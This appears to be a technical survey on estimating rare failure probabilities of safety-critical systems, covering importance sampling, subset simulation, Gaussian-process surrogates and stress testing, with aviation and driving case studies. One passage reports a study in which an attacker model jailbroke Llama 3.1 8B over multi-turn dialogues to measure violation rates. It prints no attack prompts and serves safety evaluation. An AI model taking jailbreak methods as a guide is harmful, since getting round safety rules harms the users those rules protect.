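$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{passed}}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i;\theta_k)}\,\log q(x_i;\theta)$$

Once the threshold reaches actual failure, this approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the failure distribution and the proposal. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the solution is simply the weighted average of the runs that passed. With one failure region above 4, a fraction of 10% and many runs per round, the proposal moves as follows:

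| Round | Centre of proposal | Threshold | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

The final proposal needs about 450 runs for a 10% error, on top of perhaps 1,000 per round to find it.

A poor choice of family can give the weights infinite variance. This would happen if step 4 also refitted the spread, because the last round would shrink the standard deviation to about 0.2 and the proposal would then produce large disturbances too rarely.

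With a second failure region below −4, the runs closest to failure lie on both sides and their average is near zero, so a normal proposal with fixed spread stays where it started. The tester notices this because the threshold never reaches failure. If one region were somewhat nearer than the other, the proposal would tend to drift towards the nearer one and miss the other without any warning.

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) applied adaptive importance sampling to automated braking in simulation, using robustness as the graded measure. The proposal distribution depended on the current state of the simulated scene. A high percentage of the runs it generated were failures, and those failures were likely ones.

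### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* also approaches failure in stages, but it needs no family of proposals. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it for buildings and bridges in earthquakes. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If $F_1$ is a mild event that includes every failure, $F_2$ a stricter event inside it, and so on until actual failure $F$, then

$$P(F)=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\,P(F_3\mid F_2)\,P(F_4\mid F_3)\,P(F\mid F_4)$$

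If each of these five factors is 0.1, their product is $10^{-5}$. A probability of 0.1 is easy to estimate, since about one run in ten passes. For a standard normal disturbance with failure above 4.26, which has a probability of $10^{-5}$, the stages are:

| Event | Disturbance above | Probability given the previous event | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ | 1.28 | 0.1 | $10^{-1}$ |
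| $F_2$ | 2.33 | 0.1 | $10^{-2}$ |
| $F_3$ | 3.09 | 0.1 | $10^{-3}$ |
| $F_4$ | 3.72 | 0.1 | $10^{-4}$ |
| $F$ | 4.26 | 0.1 | $10^{-5}$ |

The tester doesn't need to know these thresholds in advance, because the runs supply them. With 1,000 runs per level, the procedure that Zuev describes goes as follows:

1. **Sample.** Draw 1,000 conditions from $p(x)$, run the system and rank the runs by closeness to failure.
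2. **Set the threshold.** Place it between the 100th and 101st closest runs, so that the estimated probability of passing is 0.1.
3. **Refill.** From each of the 100 runs that passed, generate nine more conditions beyond the threshold, which makes 1,000 again.
4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until at least 100 of the 1,000 runs are actual failures.
5. **Multiply.** After $L$ thresholds, the estimate is $0.1^L$ times the fraction of the last 1,000 runs that failed.

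The refilling in step 3 uses a Markov chain, which makes each new condition by randomly changing the previous one. The algorithm proposes a small change to each disturbance separately. It always accepts a change to a more likely value, and accepts a change to a less likely one with probability equal to the new value's density divided by the old value's. The tester then runs the system under the resulting condition. If the run is still beyond the threshold, the chain moves to the new condition. Otherwise, it repeats the old one. This keeps the conditions distributed as $p(x)$ restricted to the current event.

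In Zuev's example with a true probability of $10^{-10}$, nine thresholds and 9,100 runs gave an estimate of $1.58\times10^{-10}$. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would almost certainly have found no failures.

Estimating a probability of $10^{-5}$ with a 10% error would take about 21,000 runs if all the conditions within a level were independent. Neighbouring conditions in a chain are similar, so the actual number is higher. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at roughly 100,000, a hundredth of what plain sampling needs.

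Subset simulation needs the graded measure to rank runs. If none of the first 1,000 runs fails, the failure indicator $f(x)$ is 0 for all of them and can't identify the 100 to keep. The graded measure also has to rise on the way to every kind of failure. If a tester ranks driving runs by the smallest gap to another car, the runs will move towards rear-end collisions. But if the car also sometimes fails to see a pedestrian on an empty road, those runs won't look close to failure until the pedestrian appears, and the tester may discard the conditions that lead to this failure at the first level. Arief and colleagues warn that subset simulation, like cross-entropy, can therefore underestimate the failure probability without any sign that it has done so.

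Corso and colleagues describe nearly the same procedure under the name *multilevel splitting*, and cite *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019), which applied it to driving software. Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system, as a black box. They estimated its accident probability under a model of normal traffic, and described the work as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system.

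### Guarantees for a limited number of runs

The usual error estimate for importance sampling comes from the same runs as the estimate itself, so it can't reveal a missed region. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that holds for any number of runs, even if the proposal is poor. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the conditions from a learned distribution that favours failures and the rest from $p(x)$:

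$$q(x)=\alpha\,q_{\text{learned}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p(x)$$

No weight can then exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, so a single surprising run can't dominate the result. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the failure probability is below

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results. The second term shrinks as the learned distribution improves. The third depends only on the number of runs, the confidence and $\alpha$, and it covers failures that the runs may have missed.

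If half the draws for the system with two failure regions come from the normal centred on 4 and half from $p(x)$, the estimate after 450 runs will very probably still be half the true value. The 95% upper bound is correct, but at about 0.038, or 600 times the true probability, it is far too loose to be useful.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on two simulated systems. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control had to brake behind another car. They took starting positions and speeds that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that braked at only 3 m/s². They estimated the true failure probability as 0.00845 from a plain sample of 100 million runs, and used a surrogate model to learn where the collisions were. The gap between their bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ for the standard bound from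 plain sampling. However, the draws from $p(x)$ keep the variance above zero, so the second term eventually dominates and the gap then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$.

The second system was a simulated drone, described by 12 state variables, that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs, a confidence of 99.9999% and $\alpha=0.15$, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling and a true value of about 0.0137. A small $\alpha$ worked best because the learned region missed some failures. The bound of 0.0138 looks slightly too low, since the formula gives about 0.0139 even for a perfect learned region.

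Failures are not rare in either system. To show that a failure probability is below $10^{-5}$ with 95% confidence, the third term alone requires at least 860,000 runs, even if none of them fails, while the ordinary failure-free test needs 300,000. Importance sampling saves runs because the tester assumes that the failures are in the regions the proposal samples most. A guarantee can't rest on that assumption, so the tester still needs enough draws from $p(x)$ to have a fair chance of hitting a failure region nobody has thought of.

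### Learning the measure of closeness

Image classifiers and language models have no obvious counterpart to miss distance, so Wang and colleagues learn one from examples. A neural network first turns each input into a list of numbers that separates known failures from normal cases. A formula they call a *ruler* then scores how close a new input is to the failures, for example by its position along the line from the average normal case to the average failure. They then run ordinary subset simulation using this score.

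Their first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They counted a failure when random disturbances to an image changed the classifier's answer. They tried 13 rulers on 50 images, kept the best five, and tested those on 100 new images against a reference of a million plain runs per image.

| Method | Average estimate | Average error | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (reference) | 0.00403 | – | 1,000,000 |
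| SCARCE, five rulers | 0.00402 to 0.00403 | about 0.00001 | 661,000 to 715,000 |
| Subset simulation with a hand-made measure | 0.00964 | 0.0057 | 447,000 |

SCARCE's errors were about 400 to 500 times smaller than those of ordinary subset simulation. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a badly set threshold in the older method, which made it count too many runs as failures. The test shows that a learned measure can be accurate, but not that it saves work. SCARCE used about two thirds as many runs as the reference, and plain sampling reaches a 10% error with about 25,000 runs at a failure probability of 0.004.

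The second test concerned *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules. One model attacked Llama 3.1 8B over up to 20 turns, and another classified each response as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues assumed that a fraction $\eta$ of users are attackers and that other users never cause a violation. The overall probability of a violation is $\eta$ times the attackers' success rate, which was between 5% and 25%.

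The best ruler scored responses by their position along the direction in which the judge model's internal representations varied most. For $\eta$ of at least 0.001, its estimates differed from the reference by 2.6% on average, though the reference itself was uncertain by about 28%. A type of ruler that had done well on the digits was off by 57%.

Rulers don't separate jailbreaks from harmless responses perfectly, so Wang and colleagues corrected the estimates with error rates measured on labelled examples. On a different style of attack, the old correction left an error of about 42%, and a new one reduced it to 2.9%. Even a low false-positive rate matters when attackers are rare. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and harmless responses cross the threshold a thousandth as often as jailbreaks do, the estimate doubles.

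This is a weak test of rare-event estimation because the rarity comes from multiplying by $\eta$. An analyst who accepts that assumption could use plain sampling to measure the attackers' success rate to within 10%, with between 300 and 1,900 attacks, and then multiply it by $\eta$.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high. This guards against overestimates, but a safety assessor worries mainly about underestimates. If the estimate is $10^{-5}$, the result supports the claim that the true probability is above $5\times10^{-7}$, but it sets no upper limit. SCARCE also needs examples of failures before it starts. A kind of failure missing from those examples may lie far from them and so get a low score from the ruler.

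### High-dimensional scenario spaces

Song and colleagues presented 17 research papers on testing self-driving systems to 21 practitioners at the carmaker they studied. One, by Ji and colleagues, combined subset simulation with Markov chains to estimate failure probabilities in car-following traffic. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, and named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation. Across all the papers, they noted that even simple driving situations need many parameters. They often could not tell which parameters a study had included, or how the researchers had checked the quality of the simulation.

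In one of Zuev's examples, subset simulation stayed accurate with 1,000 input variables at probabilities below $10^{-5}$, where plain sampling with the same number of runs became unreliable. But the example was unusually easy. The variables were independent and normal, the system failed when their sum was too large, and the sum itself measured how close the system was to failure. In traffic, a car's speed depends on the gap ahead, the weather and the other drivers, so engineers must estimate how all the parameters vary together before they can draw realistic scenarios. The smallest gap between cars can also change abruptly when a slight change in timing makes another driver brake or turn.

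Importance sampling can also become inefficient when there are many independent disturbances, because its weight is a product with one factor for each. Suppose a simulated flight includes 1,000 sensor errors, and the proposal shifts each by a tenth of a standard deviation in a way unrelated to failure. Together, these shifts multiply the number of runs needed by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Subset simulation avoids such weights, but it relies on Markov chains. According to *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011), the original Metropolis algorithm, which changes all the variables at once, produces highly correlated samples in high dimensions. Changing each variable separately, as in step 3 above, reduces this correlation.

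## Mapping the conditions under which a system fails

Importance sampling and subset simulation can still take thousands of runs, because they estimate the failure probability by counting failing runs. A surrogate model also uses each run to predict what would happen under similar conditions. After a few hundred tests, it can predict the failure probability at every point of the operational design domain. These predictions form a map of the failure region, and averaging them with weights from the operational model $p(x)$ gives the overall failure probability. This approach assumes that similar conditions lead to similar results.

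### Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. It treats the unknown function as random, with strongly correlated values at nearby conditions and almost independent values at distant ones. A formula called the *kernel* sets how fast the correlation falls with distance. Moss and colleagues use

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_0^2\,e^{-|x-x'|/\ell}$$

where the length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which one result carries information about another. After $n$ tests with results $z$, the prediction at a new condition $x$ and its variance are

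$$\mu(x)=\mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}z,\qquad \hat\sigma^2(x)=\sigma_0^2-\mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values between every pair of tests, and $\mathbf{k}$ those between $x$ and each test. The prediction is a weighted sum of the results, in which nearby tests usually count most. The variance is zero at a tested condition and rises to $\sigma_0^2$ far from all tests. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) points out that the variance depends only on where the tests were, not on their results. With a fixed kernel, a surprising result therefore doesn't increase the variance.

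A Gaussian process can predict any number, including −3 or 7, whereas a test result is 0 or 1. The algorithm of Moss and colleagues, *Bayesian safety validation*, therefore converts results to log-odds (*logits*) before fitting. The log-odds of exactly 0 or 1 are infinite, so it first moves a pass up to a small number $\varepsilon$ and a failure down to $1-\varepsilon$. If $\phi$ is the adjusted result and $s$ sets the steepness,

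$$z=\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}$$

The inverse formula then turns each prediction back into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the makers of the runway camera test it once, in fog with 400 metres of visibility, and it fails. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $s=1$, the failure becomes 4.6. If the length scale is 200 metres, the surrogate predicts:

| Visibility (metres) | Predicted failure probability $\hat f$ | Uncertainty $\hat\sigma$, as a share of its maximum |
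|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 600 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

If the camera then passes a test at 800 metres, the prediction at 600 metres drops to 0.5, which puts the predicted *failure boundary*, the edge of the failure region, at 600 metres.

The value 4.6 comes from the choice of $\varepsilon$ and $s$, not from any measurement. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes an alternative that treats each pass or fail as a random draw, with a probability that depends on a hidden smooth function. This avoids the invented value, but the model can then only be fitted approximately.

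### Choosing the next test

In each round, Bayesian safety validation picks three conditions, each by a different rule, runs the real system or simulator on them, and refits the surrogate model to all results so far.

1. **Explore uncertain conditions.** Choose the $x$ that maximises $\hat\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$, where $t$ is the number of the round and $\alpha$ is a constant.
2. **Refine the boundary.** Choose the $x$ that maximises $\big(\hat f(x)(1-\hat f(x))+\lambda\hat\sigma(x)\big)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$. The product $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ is largest where $\hat f$ is 0.5.
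3. **Sample likely failures.** Draw $x$ at random from the conditions where $\hat f(x)+\lambda\hat\sigma(x)$ is at least 0.5, in proportion to that sum times $p(x)$. This approximates the failure distribution, the ideal proposal for importance sampling.

Moss and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so uncertainty adds little to the second and third rules. The exponent $1/(\alpha t)$ makes the search begin with common conditions and spread to rarer ones later. With $\alpha=1$, a condition 1,000 times rarer than another has its score divided by 1,000 in the first round, by 2 in the tenth and by 1.07 in the hundredth.

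The second rule accounts for most of the reduction in test runs. In the fog example, we assume that the camera always fails below some visibility limit and always works above it. After two tests, that limit could be anywhere between 400 and 800 metres. A test at 600 metres halves the interval, and ten such halvings narrow it to about 40 centimetres. If 0.4% of approaches have visibility below the limit, plain sampling would need about 25,000 runs to estimate the failure probability with a 10% error.

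### From the map to a failure probability

For a system that always gives the same result under the same conditions, the last step uses only the surrogate. The algorithm lays a grid of 500 × 500 points over a two-dimensional domain and sets $\hat g(x_i)$ to 1 wherever $\hat f(x_i)$ is at least 0.5 and to 0 elsewhere. It then takes the weighted average

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

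The 0.5 threshold discards the uncertainty, because a prediction of 0.51 in an untested region counts the same as one of 0.99 next to a known failure. Moss and colleagues calculate an error margin only for systems with random outcomes.

There are ways to add a margin of error to the estimated failure probability. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) draws many possible functions from the fitted Gaussian process and computes a failure probability from each. The spread of these probabilities measures the uncertainty. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) labels each condition as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. An assessor could get a low and a high estimate of the failure probability by counting the undetermined conditions first as passes and then as failures.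 Both margins depend on the kernel being right.

For systems with random outcomes, the algorithm draws all three conditions at random and applies importance weights to the real results. In one test, a simulated agent failed in 0.041% of plain runs but in about 9% of the runs the algorithm chose.

### Three problems with known answers

Moss and colleagues first tested the algorithm on three artificial problems with two input variables each. The first, called Representative, has a failure region shaped like one seen in a real runway detector. The second has two separate square regions, one less likely than the other, and the third has three smooth regions. Each method had 999 tests and used the same Gaussian process, so only the choice of tests differed. The table shows the relative error in each method's estimate of the failure probability.

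| How the tests were chosen | Representative | Squares | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian safety validation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Uniform random points | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Latin hypercube (random but evenly spread) | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Sobol sequence (evenly spread by formula) | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Regular grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |

In the Mixture problem, a plain grid did almost as well. The advantage is largest for Representative, where the failure probability, calculated from the published definition, is about 4 in 100 million. Moss and colleagues also tried plain sampling with up to 252,500 runs and found no failures. At that probability, 252,500 runs had about a 1% chance of finding any.

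A surrogate's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of its failure probability. On Representative, the surrogate built from the Sobol sequence classified 99.1% of the domain correctly, yet its failure probability was off by half. Almost all of the failure probability lies in a small part of the failure region, at the edge nearest to normal operation. Moving that edge a tenth of a standard deviation away from normal operation cuts the failure probability by about 40%. Evenly spread tests leave the edge's position uncertain by more than a tenth of a standard deviation, while the second and third rules concentrate tests there.

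To see what each rule contributes, the team reran the Squares problem with 90 tests and different combinations of rules, five times each.

| Rules used | Tests that failed | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4% | 4.4% |
| Refine | 41% | 94% |
| Sample | 71% | 22% |
| Explore and refine | 19% | 18% |
| Refine and sample | 44% | 25% |
| Explore and sample | 32% | 10% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

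Boundary refinement alone did worst because it can keep refining one failure region without ever searching for the other. Moss and colleagues conclude that combining all three rules works best. The evidence for this is weak when estimating the failure probability, because exploration alone came within a percentage point of the combination, and five repetitions are too few to distinguish 3.6% from 4.4% with any confidence. The case for adding the other two rules is stronger if engineers also want examples of failures. The combination found about seven times as many failures as exploration alone, and its most likely failure was about eight times as likely as the most likely one found by exploration.

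### The runway detector

The main case study is a prototype neural network that finds the runway in images from a camera on an aircraft's nose. Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, funded the work. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the images from two variables: the descent angle, between 1 and 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, between 0.1 and 4 nautical miles. The operational model centred the angle on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and made short distances more likely than long ones. An image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway.

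The network failed on 571 of the 999 images the algorithm chose, in several separate failure regions. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058 and settled after just over 400 tests. Plain sampling would have found about 6 failures in 999 runs, and would need about 17,000 runs to estimate the probability with a 10% error.

Nobody knows the true failure probability, so a stable estimate shows only that further tests of the same kind had stopped changing the map. The estimate of 0.0058 is also for a single image. An aircraft takes many images as it passes through the whole range of distances on approach, so 0.0058 is not the chance of a failed landing. The variables did not include weather, time of day or airport, although Moss and colleagues suggest adding them. They stress that the estimate depends heavily on the operational model, which they would prefer to learn from flight data. They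 also propose flying a selection of the safe test conditions to check the simulator.

### The cost of many tests

Fitting a Gaussian process to $n$ tests requires inverting an $n\times n$ matrix, which takes time proportional to $n^3$. With ten times as many tests, a single fit takes 1,000 times as long. If the algorithm refits from scratch after every round, fitting over the whole campaign takes 10,000 times as long.

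Sparse Gaussian processes reduce computation by summarising the data with a smaller set of points. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), they trained 30 to 40 times faster than full Gaussian processes. According to the study, their uncertainty estimates may need recalibrating, because safety decisions based on 95% intervals become unreliable if fewer than 95% of results fall inside them.

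Neural networks avoid this cubic growth in computation. Parashar and colleagues used them as surrogates in their search for failures with paired systems, including driving scenarios described by 384 numbers, but they were not estimating a failure probability. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) reports that much work remains to develop surrogates that scale and also provide uncertainty estimates. It also describes how simulators that are less accurate but require less computation can help locate a failure boundary.

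### More than a few variables

A grid with 500 points per variable has 250,000 points for two variables and 62.5 billion for four. In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Booth and Renganathan (2024) replace the grid with a large random sample from $p(x)$, which the surrogate classifies. The required size of a plain random sample doesn't depend on the number of variables, but estimating a probability of $10^{-6}$ with a 10% error takes about 100 million predictions. In their most computationally demanding case, a million predictions took ten minutes on ten processors, so 100 million would take about 17 hours.

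They also found that searching for the boundary soon stops paying off. On a test function with two inputs, the estimate was no better after 150 tests than after 100, although the surrogate still misclassified some conditions near the boundary. Their method therefore has two stages:

1. **Locate the boundary.** After every ten tests, recompute the failure probability from the same random sample. Stop when two successive changes are both smaller than the sampling error that the sample would have even with a perfect surrogate.
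2. **Check the doubtful cases.** Spend the remaining tests on the members of the sample whose predicted failure probability is closest to 0.5. Use the real results for these and the surrogate's predictions for the rest.

On four test functions with two to six inputs and 150 to 600 tests, this approach was more accurate than devoting every test to the boundary, except on the simplest function, where the two were about equally accurate. The results of importance sampling guided by a surrogate varied most between repetitions.

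The method also worked on a simulated aircraft wing with seven inputs, where a failure meant too little lift for the drag. Each run took nearly half an hour. Two separate campaigns of 500 runs gave failure probabilities of 0.000337 and 0.000343. Plain sampling would need about 17 years of computing to estimate the probability with a 10% error. The close agreement between the campaigns is encouraging, but both used the same type of surrogate and could share its errors.

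Random samples solve the problem of adding up results across the map, but drawing the map also gets harder as the number of variables grows. Ten test values per variable make 100 combinations with two variables and a million with six. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) reduces many inputs to the few directions along which the result changes most, and estimates the failure probability along those directions. This helps only if a few directions account for most of the change.

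### Failure regions between the tests

A Gaussian process assumes that nearby conditions behave alike, so it predicts success in the gaps between successful tests. In the Squares problem, 999 evenly spaced tests would be about 0.32 apart, and a square failure region with sides of 0.2 could fit between them. A region of that size among the most common conditions would have a probability of about 0.0064, which is higher than the total failure probability estimated for the runway detector.

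Assessors can rule out such gaps only with a further assumption. *A Hough transform approach to safety-aware scalar field mapping using Gaussian Processes* (2026) proves a safety guarantee for the points of a test grid and extends it to the space between those points by assuming a limit on how fast the measured quantity can change. If two aircraft pass 300 metres apart in one test, and the distance can't change by more than 100 metres per degree of heading, they can't collide within 3 degrees of that heading. A pass or fail result jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no such limit. The argument therefore needs a graded measure and a justification for the limit.

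Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, still run some tests under conditions that the surrogate predicts are safe. Like Dietrich and colleagues, they mix draws from a learned distribution with ordinary draws from $p(x)$, but they reduce the share of ordinary draws with each batch. This share shrinks slowly enough that, with unlimited testing, the method would eventually reach every part of the domain. In one experiment, the five starting tests missed three of the four failure regions, but the method had found all four by the 45th test.

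The protection is weaker when tests are limited. The share of ordinary draws in batch $n$ is $0.3\,n^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, 100 batches of five tests include only about 28 ordinary draws, which together have a 3% chance of hitting a region whose probability is 0.001.

Their estimate also corrects for the surrogate's errors by adding the weighted average difference between the real results and the surrogate's predictions, much like the correction for simulator error from paired tests. However, a Gaussian process fitted to noise-free results reproduces them exactly, so the difference is zero for every test used in the fit. Only tests run since the last fit can reveal an error. The method's good results, such as an accurate estimate of a probability of $4.7\times10^{-6}$ from fewer than 100 tests on a model of a steel shaft, therefore come mostly from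 a good surrogate.

It is unclear which of the two newer methods is better. The 2024 study rejects importance sampling as too variable for small numbers of tests, while the 2026 study builds its method around it. The 2026 comparison does not include the earlier two-stage design.

### The choice of kernel

Moss and colleagues set the kernel by hand, with both $\ell$ and $\sigma_0$ at about 0.9. The length scale can change the map a great deal. In the fog example, with a length scale of 200 metres, a single failure at 400 metres gave a predicted failure probability of 0.56 at 1,000 metres. A length scale of 1,000 metres would raise that prediction to 0.93. Moss and colleagues also use the same length scale for every input, so for the runway detector, one degree of descent angle counts as much as one nautical mile unless someone rescales the inputs.

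Engineers can estimate the length scale from the test results instead, but an ordinary kernel still applies the same value across the whole domain. A camera may respond gradually to thickening fog but suddenly stop detecting the runway when the sun enters the frame. For such cases, Booth and Renganathan used deep Gaussian processes. These models stretch or compress the input space with one Gaussian process and then fit another to the result, so predictions can change slowly in one region and sharply in another. The team applied them to the aircraft wing and to a test function with flat areas separated by a steep drop.

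The shape of the kernel matters too. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) searches for critical driving scenarios with a squared exponential kernel, which assumes much smoother changes than Moss and colleagues' kernel does. A driving function that brakes in one scenario but not in a nearly identical one violates that assumption. For simulators whose output jumps like this, *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* compares Gaussian process regression with methods that learn only which side of the boundary each condition is on.

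## Finding and grouping different kinds of failure

A certifier can use a failure probability to judge how often a system fails, but an engineer who wants to reduce failures needs to know what they have in common. The runway camera's original 1% failure probability combined failures on unlit runways in fog with failures caused by low sun in clear air. A sunshade over the lens might prevent the glare but wouldn't help on an unlit runway.

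ACAS X instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. On one set of six million simulated encounters, a prototype lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision to 0.000174, from 0.000218 with the older system, TCAS. That figure doesn't show how to fix the failures that remained. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for those failures. In some, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so obeying the instruction brought them closer together. In others, a pilot suddenly climbed towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Earlier alerts would help in these cases, but there would also be more needless alerts. With three aircraft, all three sometimes received conflicting coordination messages and flew at the same climb rate, which is a fault in the messaging.

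Engineers need a varied collection of failures before they can sort them into modes. They then have to choose which details to compare and how similar two failures must be to belong to the same mode. A surrogate model can map failure boundaries when there are only a few variables, but a sequence of sensor errors may contain hundreds.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A learning agent controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as other pilots' manoeuvres, and improves by trial and error. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the simulation, the agent tries to maximise

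$$\prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

Lee and colleagues turn this into a reward for each step:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

The miss distance $d$ guides the agent before it has found any failure. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus $R_E$ is large enough, the most likely failure has the highest total reward.

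The team searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulated runs each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain simulation found none. For the other 82 encounters, the team could not tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or the search had missed one. The 18% is not a failure probability, because the team chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble.

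A variant runs two systems side by side and rewards the agent when only one of them fails. The team searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. In some of the 28, ACAS X alerted later than TCAS. Its designers had accepted later alerts to avoid unnecessary ones, but later alerts leave too little time when aircraft climb or descend fast.

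The method's main weakness is *mode collapse*: once the agent has learned one way to cause a failure, it tends to repeat it.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) instead set out to generate many different failures using a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. The model learns to reverse the step-by-step addition of random noise to its training examples, and can then turn pure noise into new examples. Here each example is a whole sequence of disturbances, labelled with its robustness $r$, which measures how far the run stayed from failure.

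1. **Start.** Simulate sequences drawn from $p(x)$, train the model on them, and set a threshold so that a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the runs have lower robustness.
2. **Generate.** Ask the model for new sequences with robustness between the threshold and failure, and simulate them.
3. **Select and retrain.** Train the model again on all the runs so far that are at or below the threshold.
4. **Tighten.** Set the next threshold from the new runs, and repeat until it reaches failure:

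$$r_{i+1}=\max\big(r_{\text{fail}},\ \text{the }\alpha\text{-quantile of the new runs' robustness}\big)$$

Unlike the cross-entropy method, this selection rule does not weight the runs by $p(x)/q(x)$, so common failures may not appear in their true proportions.

Delecki and colleagues checked this by comparing 1,000 generated sequences with 1,000 failures from plain simulation. For a simulated lunar lander with a failure probability of $5.6\times10^{-7}$, collecting those failures took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. *Coverage* is the share of these true failures with at least one generated sequence close by.

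| System | Method | Runs that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion sampling | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Diffusion sampling | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |

On the lander, stress testing produced more failures but almost no variety among them. The true failures had two modes, in which constant errors in the perceived position and tilt made the lander drift off one side of the pad or the other.

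The failures of some systems don't form clear modes. Delecki and colleagues found no separate groups in the F-16's disturbances. In one scenario of *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the failures were widely scattered, with no prominent mode.

### A commercial self-driving truck

Researchers had tried both methods mainly on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied them to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, supported the study and employs three of its authors. In the simulations, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. A standard academic driving model crashed in 40.1% of plain simulations, but the commercial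 planner crashed in none.

The stress-testing agent received a reward of $\log p$ for each step's noise and no bonus for a collision. An episode without a collision brought a penalty of $b+c\,d_{\min}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest gap to the car. With $b=5{,}000$ and $c=1{,}000$, the penalty for missing by three metres was 8,000, so the agent got a higher total reward by causing a collision, even with very unlikely noise. For diffusion sampling, robustness was $d_{\min}$, and the model was retrained on the least safe 30% of runs.

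| | Plain simulation | Stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation episodes | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Episodes with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the noise | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision, evaluation only | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |
| Same, with training included | – | $0.06 | $2.25 |

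Both methods chose the noise to cause collisions, so 94.6% and 3.1% are not failure probabilities. In the team's tuning runs, the same truck with the same noise model crashed in 45% of episodes when $b$ was 500 and in 96% when $b$ was 10,000. Despite the study's title, these percentages are not importance-weighted. Only the plain runs support a claim about failure probability. They had no collisions in 2,000 episodes, so if the noise model is right, the failure probability in this scenario is below 0.15% with 95% confidence.

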